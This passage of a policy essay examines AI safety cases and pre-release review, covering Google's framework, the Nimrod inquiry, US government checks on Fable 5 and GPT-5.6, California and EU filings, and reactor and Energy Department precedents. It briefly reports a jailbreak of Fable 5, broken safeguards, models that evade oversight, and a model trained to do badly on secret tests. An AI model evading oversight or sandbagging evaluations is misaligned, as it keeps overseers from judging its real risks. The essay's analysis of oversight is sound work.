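
Google makes safety cases a formal condition of some releases. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April, sets five Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google must write a safety case when a model reaches one of these levels. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

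| Area | When Google needs an approved safety case |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation | Before outside deployment |
| Accelerating or automating AI research | Before outside deployment and before high-risk internal deployment |

An "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before the deployment goes ahead. Google does not say which body this is. The one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but no named committee or outside reviewer. The newsletter frontierrisk said in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the new version improved the framework overall, but called this section thin and objected to the reliance on internal judgement. The criticism is fair, because without knowing who approves a case, nobody outside Google can tell whether the approvers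 also built the model or answer to those who want to sell it.

Google has a rule for reopening approvals. Staff may update a safety case after an incident or other new information, and must send any material update back to the same governance function. This is close to the rule in Heron's design, except that Google decides what is material.

Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. Models that reach this tier need an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case. One of the two tracked levels concerns stealth and situational awareness, the subjects of the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model could therefore become able to get around basic oversight without Google needing a safety case for it, unless the model also reached a critical level. Google would still have to assess the risk periodically, including from high-risk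 internal use, but it would not have to write a full argument that a reviewer could challenge.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can satisfy every formal requirement and still miss the danger it was meant to find. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot-air pipe because of design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades.

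The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have caught those flaws. BAE Systems wrote it for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and had not told its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

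The Nimrod safety case formally had an author, a customer and an independent reviewer, but the reviewer, QinetiQ, did not examine the evidence. Heron's design requires a reviewer to submit test results and an argument against the claim along with a signature, which would have made QinetiQ's failure easier to see. The failure could still have happened, because a lazy reviewer can run a trivial test.

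Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases" that focus on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities reviewed and rejected this idea. Feakins and colleagues still share the concern behind it, and warn that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", an exercise in confirming what everybody already believes.

### Objections to a single case

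The most serious objection is that the people who write a safety case have the job of showing that the system is safe, so they tend to collect evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a good safety case does gather evidence about risks from the start of development, which is true but does little to prevent bad safety cases.

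A better remedy is to pay someone to argue against the safety case. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that DeepMind's system was unsafe by writing three *counter-cases*, structured arguments against the main parts of the original safety case. In one, they disputed the comparison between overseeing an AI and overseeing an employee, since an AI can act faster and produce more work than people can check. Heron's developer could require a counter-case before each release and have the team that wrote the main case answer it in writing.

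Reviewers may also adopt the safety case's framing of the problem. If Heron's case discusses pathogens and hacking, a reviewer will probably check those sections and never ask about fraud. Separating the reviewers makes this worse in one respect, because no reviewer is assigned a danger that falls outside the four claims. Barrett and colleagues noticed that DeepMind's categories left out harm from a combination of human misuse and a misaligned model.

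Reviewers can reduce this problem if, before opening the safety case, they list the ways Heron could cause harm. They can then compare their lists with the developer's. Barrett and colleagues also recommend this, although their own review began with reading the case. One of Heron's reviewers should also be assigned to look for dangers that none of the claims cover. This takes longer than checking a finished argument, but it gives the reviewers a chance to find something the developer never considered.

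Length is a more ordinary problem. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model is 217 pages long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi praised the amount of detail but often could not tell what the scores meant. The newsletter also found that Google sometimes switched between older models in its comparisons, so that the new one always came out ahead. Readers might have noticed this sooner in a much shorter report.

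Some length is unavoidable, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) helps readers by giving the key assumptions about loss of control their own section. Heron's case could go further and open with one page listing every claim with its reviewer, the latest verdict and any unanswered objection. If BAE had put the share of open and unclassified hazards on the first page, its customer could hardly have overlooked it.

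It is less clear whether safety cases lead to better decisions than other ways of presenting the same evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, observed in 2011 that papers on safety cases mostly explained how to prepare them and did not test whether they worked. The review of DeepMind's case shows that outsiders can find mistakes in a published argument. But it is a single review with no comparison group, and no release depended on it. Developers could test the method by giving some committees a safety case and others the underlying test reports, with the same flaw planted in both, and comparing how many in each group find it.

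## Government review before release, and one file for several authorities

A developer cannot base its safety case on evidence it is not allowed to see. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that it cannot fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Some government testers have the necessary clearance, and they do not depend on the developer for income. A government can also use the law to stop a release, whereas outside evaluators can only publish a warning or refuse to take part. In the United States, though, the officials who test models have mostly lacked the power to stop a release.

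### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It put the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge and gave them 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a framework under which developers could submit models. The NSA director consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

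A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order's wording puts the 30 days before this limited release, although CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes them only as coming before release. Heron's developer would therefore submit the model before its 40 vetted companies got it. This is a good time for a review because no customer depends on the model yet, although 2,000 employees would probably have been using Heron for weeks.

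Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access and that an early, unsigned version would have made vetting mandatory. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

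The review also covers only hacking. A good result would not show whether the biology filters work or whether Heron deceives its users. If Heron's developer treated the result as approval of the whole model and dropped its outside evaluator, no outsider would test for those dangers before the limited release.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The government has kept both its test questions and its evaluation framework from the public. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details. The White House went through it with companies the next day but did not release it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The text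 was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Governments have good reason to keep the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. They have much less reason to hide the criteria for which models must be reviewed. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy points out that thresholds in export rules, such as encryption key length, have long been public, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls for the same approach to AI, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether it will face a review. Publishing the thresholds would reveal little to attackers and would let outsiders notice if a model that should have been reviewed was not.

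Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to validate either. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose standard they were checking than of the developers.

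### Fable 5 withdrawn for 19 days

Two events in June 2026, while agencies were still writing the framework, showed what the government could do without it.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

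The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the method mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but without a written explanation from the government, outsiders could not check who was right.

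In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours together attacking these safeguards. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic had openly said that narrower ones probably existed. But no rule set how much resistance was enough, so these tests could not settle whether Fable should stay on sale.

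The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

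Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety review. They govern who may receive a technology, so the directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring a foreign engineer at Anthropic. They also allowed the government to act only after hundreds of millions of people had the model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a "statutory process" that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

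### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The second intervention came before a launch. On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

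OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company confirmed that it had limited access at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. De Mooy says the restricted stage lasted two weeks.

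OpenAI's own rules did not require such a restriction. The company had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the series, fell short of the Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete attack unaided. The government therefore added a gate that OpenAI would probably have left out, which is the most useful thing a second reviewer with different priorities can do. OpenAI used the extra time to have experts keep attacking the safeguards and to check how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work.

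It is hard to tell whether the delay was worthwhile, because the government published neither its evidence nor its reasons for choosing the partners. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had access under the wider process by August, with no published criteria for joining. Early access to a powerful security tool is commercially valuable, so selective access can favour some companies over their competitors even if nobody intends it to.

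De Mooy proposes a maximum length for each review, a fixed set of possible outcomes with written reasons, and an appeal to a different authority. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. I think the review period should start only when the reviewers have everything they need, because a developer could otherwise submit a model with incomplete records and wait for the deadline.

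### What the two testing institutes can do

The Commerce Department, which took Fable 5 off the market, also houses the government's civilian testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls CAISI a "bit player" and says Britain's institute is far larger and more powerful.

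The British institute's influence comes from its skill and willingness to publish, since it too depends on developers' cooperation. For example, it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not properly test the repaired version. A body with a veto could have withheld approval until it had properly tested the repairs.

| Body | What it examines | Why developers take part | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
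| NSA-led review | Hacking ability | Voluntary framework | No |
| CAISI | Models that developers submit | Voluntary agreements | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, safeguards and alignment | Voluntary cooperation | No |
| Commerce Department's export office | Who may receive the technology | Legal order | Yes, in effect |

De Mooy relays a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Customers, other governments and rival experts can no longer learn from the tests or point out errors, though the tests may be as good as before.

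Letting one of these bodies test on behalf of the others makes sense for some of the work, but not all of it. Two institutes that run the same hacking exercises on the same version of a model will mostly find the same things, so they could divide the exercises and share the transcripts. But NSA testers may know about attack methods that the British cannot see, and the British examine alignment, which the American order leaves out. Review by a second government is also a safeguard against political pressure on the first. In June, a published British opinion on the Fable jailbreak would have helped people judge whether the Commerce Department or Anthropic had the better case.

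### One file for California and the EU

Developers also have to comply with laws that require documents but don't give officials a chance to test the model before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties include publishing a safety framework and reviewing it each year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code of practice, uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

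OpenAI's framework of May 2026 answers both.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU Code | OpenAI's shared paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published in full view of the public | Full version for the AI Office, with a public summary | One public document serves as the Californian framework and the European summary |
| Report on each model | Public report before deployment | Report to the AI Office | One type of report, with a different name in each place |
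| Internal use | Summary of catastrophic risks to the state every three months | Part of the risk assessment | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that evade oversight |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Report to the AI Office | One internal response plan decides what to report to whom |
| Responsible company | OpenAI OpCo LLC | OpenAI Ireland Limited | Both named |

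Using one file for several authorities is mostly harmless and saves work. California and the EU both want to know how the company identifies dangers, what test results would worry it, who makes decisions and how it protects its model weights. Describing the same process twice would mainly create a risk of contradictions. The file could also serve other states. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all rely on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

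The shared file is weaker where one regime requires more than the other. The EU Code covers harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it, although it sets three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. It argues that monitoring after release often handles manipulation better than testing before release. That may be true, but it leaves almost nothing on manipulation to review before release.

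A shared file also exposes both authorities to the same errors. Suppose OpenAI set the threshold for its second hacking tier too high, so that a dangerous model counted as tier 1. Officials in Sacramento and Brussels would read the same definition and test results, and each might be reassured that the other had not objected. Separate companies are responsible for the file in the United States and Europe, and the Irish company's board oversees it for EU purposes. But a subsidiary's directors will find it hard to resist a decision that the parent has already made.

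### What neither authority checks

Neither California nor the EU's AI Office has to approve a model before its release or repeat the developer's tests. The law therefore requires the company to publish information but lets it decide whether to release the model. If OpenAI reports that a model falls below a hacking threshold, it can include that statement in both files without any official verifying it. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators, with some exemptions, but they report evidence and do not decide whether the model can be released.

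California can punish a false statement about compliance with a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies with the heaviest duties, and trivial for the largest. Someone must also discover the falsehood first. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The quarterly summaries on internal use partly remedy this by giving officials regular information, but the developer writes those too.

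*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more hopeful. In its account, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose their evidence and empowers public bodies to verify it. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. The report accepts that further legislation should follow SB 53. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents.

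The two views are compatible. Power to verify a developer's claims is useful only if the state has people who can do it, and checking claims about a new model requires rare skills. The report's list of contributors illustrates the shortage. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to the Californian office that receives SB 53 reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean that officials may be checking the claims of former colleagues.

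Verification also needs money. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, supplied free by OpenAI, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A public verifier would need its own budget and preferably a different developer's model to read the logs.

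California has started to build this capacity. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence. On 18 November 2026 he also published recommendations that go much further. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If legislators adopted all of this, an outsider would have to test Heron before each of its four gates. These are still only proposals, and a developer could release dozens of models before the first certified verifier starts work.

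### Proposals for one recognised reviewer

Other proposals would create a national system, and they differ most on who picks the reviewer and whether a release has to wait.

The loosest arrangement is already in force. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as accepting that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

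On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first board committee review by that same date, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may therefore start a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. That could help if the auditor makes the standards stricter, but the auditor could also end up judging rules it helped to write.

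Some proposals are stronger. In June, OpenAI called for independent audits and mandatory CAISI tests of the most powerful models before release. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, and the think tank Third Way wants mandatory vetting. In his November essay, Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside developers. It would also let the government block risky training and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A body that only writes standards leaves release decisions to the developer, whereas Amodei's law would give officials power at the earliest gate, where outsiders currently have none.

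The first argument for a single reviewer is that few people have the skills to do the work. Five half-staffed agencies would probably be worse than one good agency at testing whether a model can break into a hardened network. A single review could also be faster. If three governments each took 30 days in turn, Heron would wait 90 days, longer than two of its developer's six-week release cycles. But the governments could save most of that time by testing at the same time, so speed is a better argument for coordinating the reviews than for abolishing two of them.

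A single reviewer also stops developers from shopping for a lenient one. Suppose three firms can certify Heron and each wrongly passes a flawed model 20% of the time, with unrelated errors:

| Rule | Chance that a flawed Heron gets through |
|---|---|
| The developer may try all three and needs one approval | 48.8% (1 − 0.8³) |
| One recognised reviewer decides | 20% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% (0.2³) |

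The White House accord comes closest to the first row, although its auditors do not certify models for release. A single recognised reviewer would be clearly better than letting developers shop for one, but much weaker than several reviewers who must all agree. A cheaper fix would be for the state to assign one of the three firms by lot. The risk would be 20% without a monopoly, and no firm could win business by being lenient. California's register of auditors could be a starting point.

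If the only recognised reviewer overlooks a kind of attack, every developer's models can pass with the same vulnerability. The reviewer could also come to serve the interests of the companies it deals with most. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies had read the White House framework while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the text published. The Decoder notes that mandatory federal tests would favour large, well-funded companies such as OpenAI, which asked for them. The government need not reject the tests for this reason, but it should pay for small developers' reviews and publish what it expects.

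Political pressure worries me more than capture because one case already shows how it might work. Before the release of Mythos Preview, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the trusted-partner provision could invite "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Nothing in the public record proves that this dispute influenced the June export order. But an official who can block a model in secret can punish an opponent or approve a friend's unsafe model, and outsiders would struggle to tell either from an honest decision.

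A better arrangement would divide the work between a public body and several accredited testers. The public body could set the minimum standard and hold the legal power to stop a release, with written reasons and a right of appeal. The testers, whom the developer would not choose, could supply the evidence and publish their conclusions even when the public body disagrees. This would keep most of the benefit of pooled expertise, since the testers could share methods and facilities, and it would prevent an official from hiding their own mistake.

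Congress would have to create most of this. De Mooy describes one bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would set a federal floor for AI legislation. If that floor is only a minimum, states could still demand more, and developers would still face several authorities.

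Congress may have enough votes to pass a bill, but probably not enough to override a veto. After the November elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster are within reach because several Republican senators also want action. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where Democrats will have at least 250. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents to Congress. These would give reviewers more evidence, but a developer could still release a model without waiting for anyone outside the company to read that evidence.

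## What nuclear power, public projects and aviation show about merged approvals

American officials have merged approvals for federal buildings, nuclear reactors and aircraft for decades. In each case they decided that two reviews largely overlapped, and they named an independent check that would remain. That check worked best in reactor licensing and worst in aviation, where 346 people died in two crashes.

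### Combined decisions at the Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy builds laboratories, waste treatment plants and nuclear weapons factories. Its *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), usually called Order 413.3C, normally requires projects that cost more than $50 million to pass five "critical decisions". Officials approve, in order, the need for the project, the chosen approach, a *baseline* of scope, cost and schedule, the start of construction, and the start of operations. Each approval lets the department commit more resources.

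A project team may ask for approval of the approach, the baseline and the start of construction all at once. A team that does so asserts that the department would gain nothing from studying more alternatives, that the requirements are well known, and that the team can set a reliable cost and schedule. The order allows this for contracts that cover both design and construction, which work best for simple projects such as roads, offices and copies of earlier buildings. The team must explain each merger in a written plan. Under the order, such tailoring does not permit the team to omit requirements, and nuclear safety requirements stay under separate rules.

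Requiring AI developers to make the same kind of assertion could be useful. To merge the gates for internal deployment and limited release, Heron's developer would have to state in writing that it had nothing to learn from employees' use before customers got the model. Few reviewers would accept that after OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model in July 2026. A weakness of the order is that the official who approves the project also approves the plan to merge its reviews, so nobody outside the project's chain of command has to agree that the merger is sensible.

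The order is stricter about phasing. Officials may never split the baseline decision, but they may divide a large project into smaller ones, each useful by itself and with its own baseline. The later decisions on each piece then go to an official whose rank matches the cost of that piece. The order includes a worked example of four projects that cost $460 million together, which shows how much this can change:

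| Check | One project of $460 million | Four projects of $40, $80, $140 and $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Later approvals | An under secretary | The head of the programme office or someone lower; the smallest project falls below the order's usual threshold |
| Review of the baseline | The department's Office of Project Management | The programme's own support office, for the three larger projects |
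| Independent cost estimate | Covers all $460 million | Covers the two largest, worth $340 million |
| Yearly peer review | Required | Not normally required |

The order states the rule on approvals. The other rows assume that officials apply the review thresholds to each piece in the same way. AI rules could easily have the same loophole. If a regulator required outside review for any release to more than ten million people, a developer could avoid it by releasing a model to nine million at a time. The depth of review should therefore depend on how widely the developer plans to release the model eventually.

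### What the department cut, and what auditors found

The new order took effect on 5 August 2026. It replaced Order 413.3B, the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2010). The old order had nearly the same rules on combining decisions but required independent review of much smaller projects.

| Independent check | Applied under the old order from | Applies under the new order from |
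|---|---|---|
| Baseline review by the Office of Project Management | $100 million | $300 million |
| Yearly peer review | $100 million | $300 million |
| Outside review of readiness to build | $750 million | $1 billion |
| Independent cost estimate before the baseline and before construction | $100 million | $100 million |
| Technical safety review of nuclear facilities | Every such project under the order | Every such project under the order |

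The threshold for the cost estimate stayed the same, and the department could not have changed it alone. Congress has made these estimates a condition of funding since 2011, according to *DOE Project Streamlining*, a July 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An agency can drop a check that rests only on its own order whenever it wants, and a developer can do the same with a check in its safety policy, as the nine versions of Anthropic's policy show.

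The cuts began with a memorandum from the Energy Secretary in March 2025. Of the department's 80 active projects at the sites GAO examined, 66 were small enough to be affected. The Office of Science handed approval of 20 projects to the directors of the laboratories building them, who work for contractors, not the government. Its officials argued that federal approval duplicated the directors' own review of the same documents. But lawyers for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the department's nuclear weapons work, concluded that such approvals are inherently governmental and that contractors cannot give them.

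I find the lawyers' view more convincing, at least as a matter of good practice. A laboratory director usually wants the new building and a federal official has less reason to, so a second review is useful even though it duplicates some work. The Office of Science's change removed the independent reviewer, though it kept the same question and evidence.

The NNSA won approval to combine the decisions on need and approach, and to limit some independent reviews to those the law requires. Its officials told GAO that badly coordinated reviews can delay projects, while a single integrated review can give decision-makers a clearer picture. GAO accepted that the changes might save money, but warned that they could also make cost estimates less reliable and delay the discovery of problems. It was too early to tell what effect the changes had, and the Department of Energy had not set any goals for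 measuring it.

The department has agreed to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones by September 2027. The Office of Science kept federal approval for eight projects, for reasons that included staff shortages, poor performance, unsettled scope and nuclear hazards. The delegated projects were therefore easier to begin with, and will probably do better in the comparison even if delegation makes no difference. The department plans to match projects by scope and complexity, which should remove some of this bias. An AI developer that compared lightly reviewed models with fully reviewed ones would face the same problem, because it would have chosen the safest-looking models for light review.

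### Do the reviews work?

GAO's *Department of Energy* (2007) describes a project that officials sped up in 2004 and began without an independent review of its cost and schedule. The project was meant to demonstrate a new way of treating waste at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington state. Its estimated cost more than tripled, to about $230 million, before the department made it follow the normal rules.

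This supports only a limited conclusion, because an independent reviewer might have missed the technical problems too. The same report also found that projects across the department had not substantially improved since the reviews were introduced. The old order's stricter thresholds did not prevent later trouble either. GAO reported in 2026 that cost overruns on the NNSA's major construction projects grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025. People who want fewer reviews can fairly cite this record, but GAO credited frequent peer reviews with helping the Office of Science keep its projects on track in the 2000s.

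A uranium processing factory in Tennessee shows why having a reviewer may not be enough. According to GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), the department approved a $6.5 billion baseline in 2018 with 85% confidence that the project would stay within it, but the project needed a new baseline by 2024.

| Who estimated | Cost | Completion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Office of Project Management, as outside reviewer | $10.5 billion | July 2032 | 95% |
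| The NNSA, which is building the factory | $10.3 billion | October 2031 | 50% |
| The deputy secretary's final decision | $10.35 billion | January 2032 | 70% |

The reviewers wanted a target that the project would almost certainly meet, and the deputy secretary chose one that it had a 30% chance of missing. He was entitled to, since the reviewers only advise. But anyone who heard only that the baseline had passed an external review would think it safer than it was.

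The same reviewers found in 2023 that the contractor's scheduling of some tasks had materially misrepresented the cost and progress of finished work. The contractor had also used 90% of its reserve for unexpected problems by April 2021, more than four years before the planned end of the project, which made the overruns look smaller. Officials who relied on those figures would have been misled no matter how many approval gates the project had.

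The remaining reviews also need staff. The Office of Project Management lost about 60% of its staff in 2025, according to GAO. Raising the thresholds cuts its workload, which may partly offset the loss. If it doesn't, the largest projects will still get external reviews, but the reviewers will have less time to question a contractor's numbers.

### One licence to build and run a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally licensed reactors in two steps under a set of rules called Part 50. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a company obtained a permit to build the plant, then a licence to operate it once construction was largely finished. The company could start work before completing the design, but regulators and opponents could reopen questions about the design after the company had spent billions. GAIN (2021), an Energy Department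 initiative that helps nuclear developers, lists repeated hearings and delays late in the process among the disadvantages of this approach.

In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which allows a single combined licence for construction and operation. The aim was to settle safety and environmental questions early and encourage standard designs, according to the NRC's *Early site permits, standard design certifications, and combined licenses*. A company can get a site approved in advance and use a reactor design the NRC has already certified without arguing about that design again. Under the rules, each application still goes to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts outside the NRC's staff.

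The combined licence still leaves a gate between building a reactor and running it. Each licence lists many inspections and tests, with criteria for passing them. GAIN gives the example of a pump that must move more than 100 gallons a minute. The company tests the pump and reports the result, and the NRC reviews the report and carries out some inspections itself. The reactor may not operate until the NRC finds that the plant meets every criterion, according to the NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors*. Between 210 and 285 days before the company plans to load fuel, the NRC also gives the public a "very narrow" opportunity to request a hearing on whether the plant meets the criteria.

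The reform therefore replaced a broad second review with a narrow one. Opponents can no longer challenge the reactor's design at the end, only whether the company built what the NRC approved. The public loses something by this, especially if new knowledge casts doubt on the design. But a finding that the company did not build what was approved could still stop the plant from opening.

Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, were the first American reactors to go through the whole process.

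| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2009 | The NRC grants an early site permit |
| December 2011 | The NRC certifies the amended design of the AP1000, the reactor model used at Vogtle |
| February 2012 | The NRC issues combined licences for both units |
| August 2022 and July 2023 | The NRC finds that Unit 3, and then Unit 4, meets all the criteria |
| July 2023 and April 2024 | The units begin commercial operation |

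The owners had expected to finish in 2016 and 2017. The cost more than doubled, to over $30 billion, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. Most of this trouble had little to do with the form of the licence, because poor planning and construction would have been expensive under either set of rules.

The licence did affect how the builders handled changes, because it fixed so much of the design in advance that they needed the NRC's permission when they found that some details did not work in practice. The NRC approved well over 100 amendments, and for some it let construction continue at the owners' risk while it considered the request. Settling questions early moved much of the review into the construction period. This is inconvenient for builders, but it means that a regulator saw the significant changes.

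In 2021, NRC inspectors checking the construction of Unit 3 found that workers had not properly separated some safety-related electrical cables from others, and that the company had been too slow to find and correct such faults. A design review could not have caught these problems, because the design was fine. The company had to fix the cables before it could load fuel.

Part 52 has not made the older route obsolete. eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals* shows that the NRC's newer rules, Part 53, offer both separate and combined licences. Settling everything at once most benefits companies with a proven design. A company that is still working on its design may prefer to keep some freedom to change it.

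### Boeing's employees acting for the regulator

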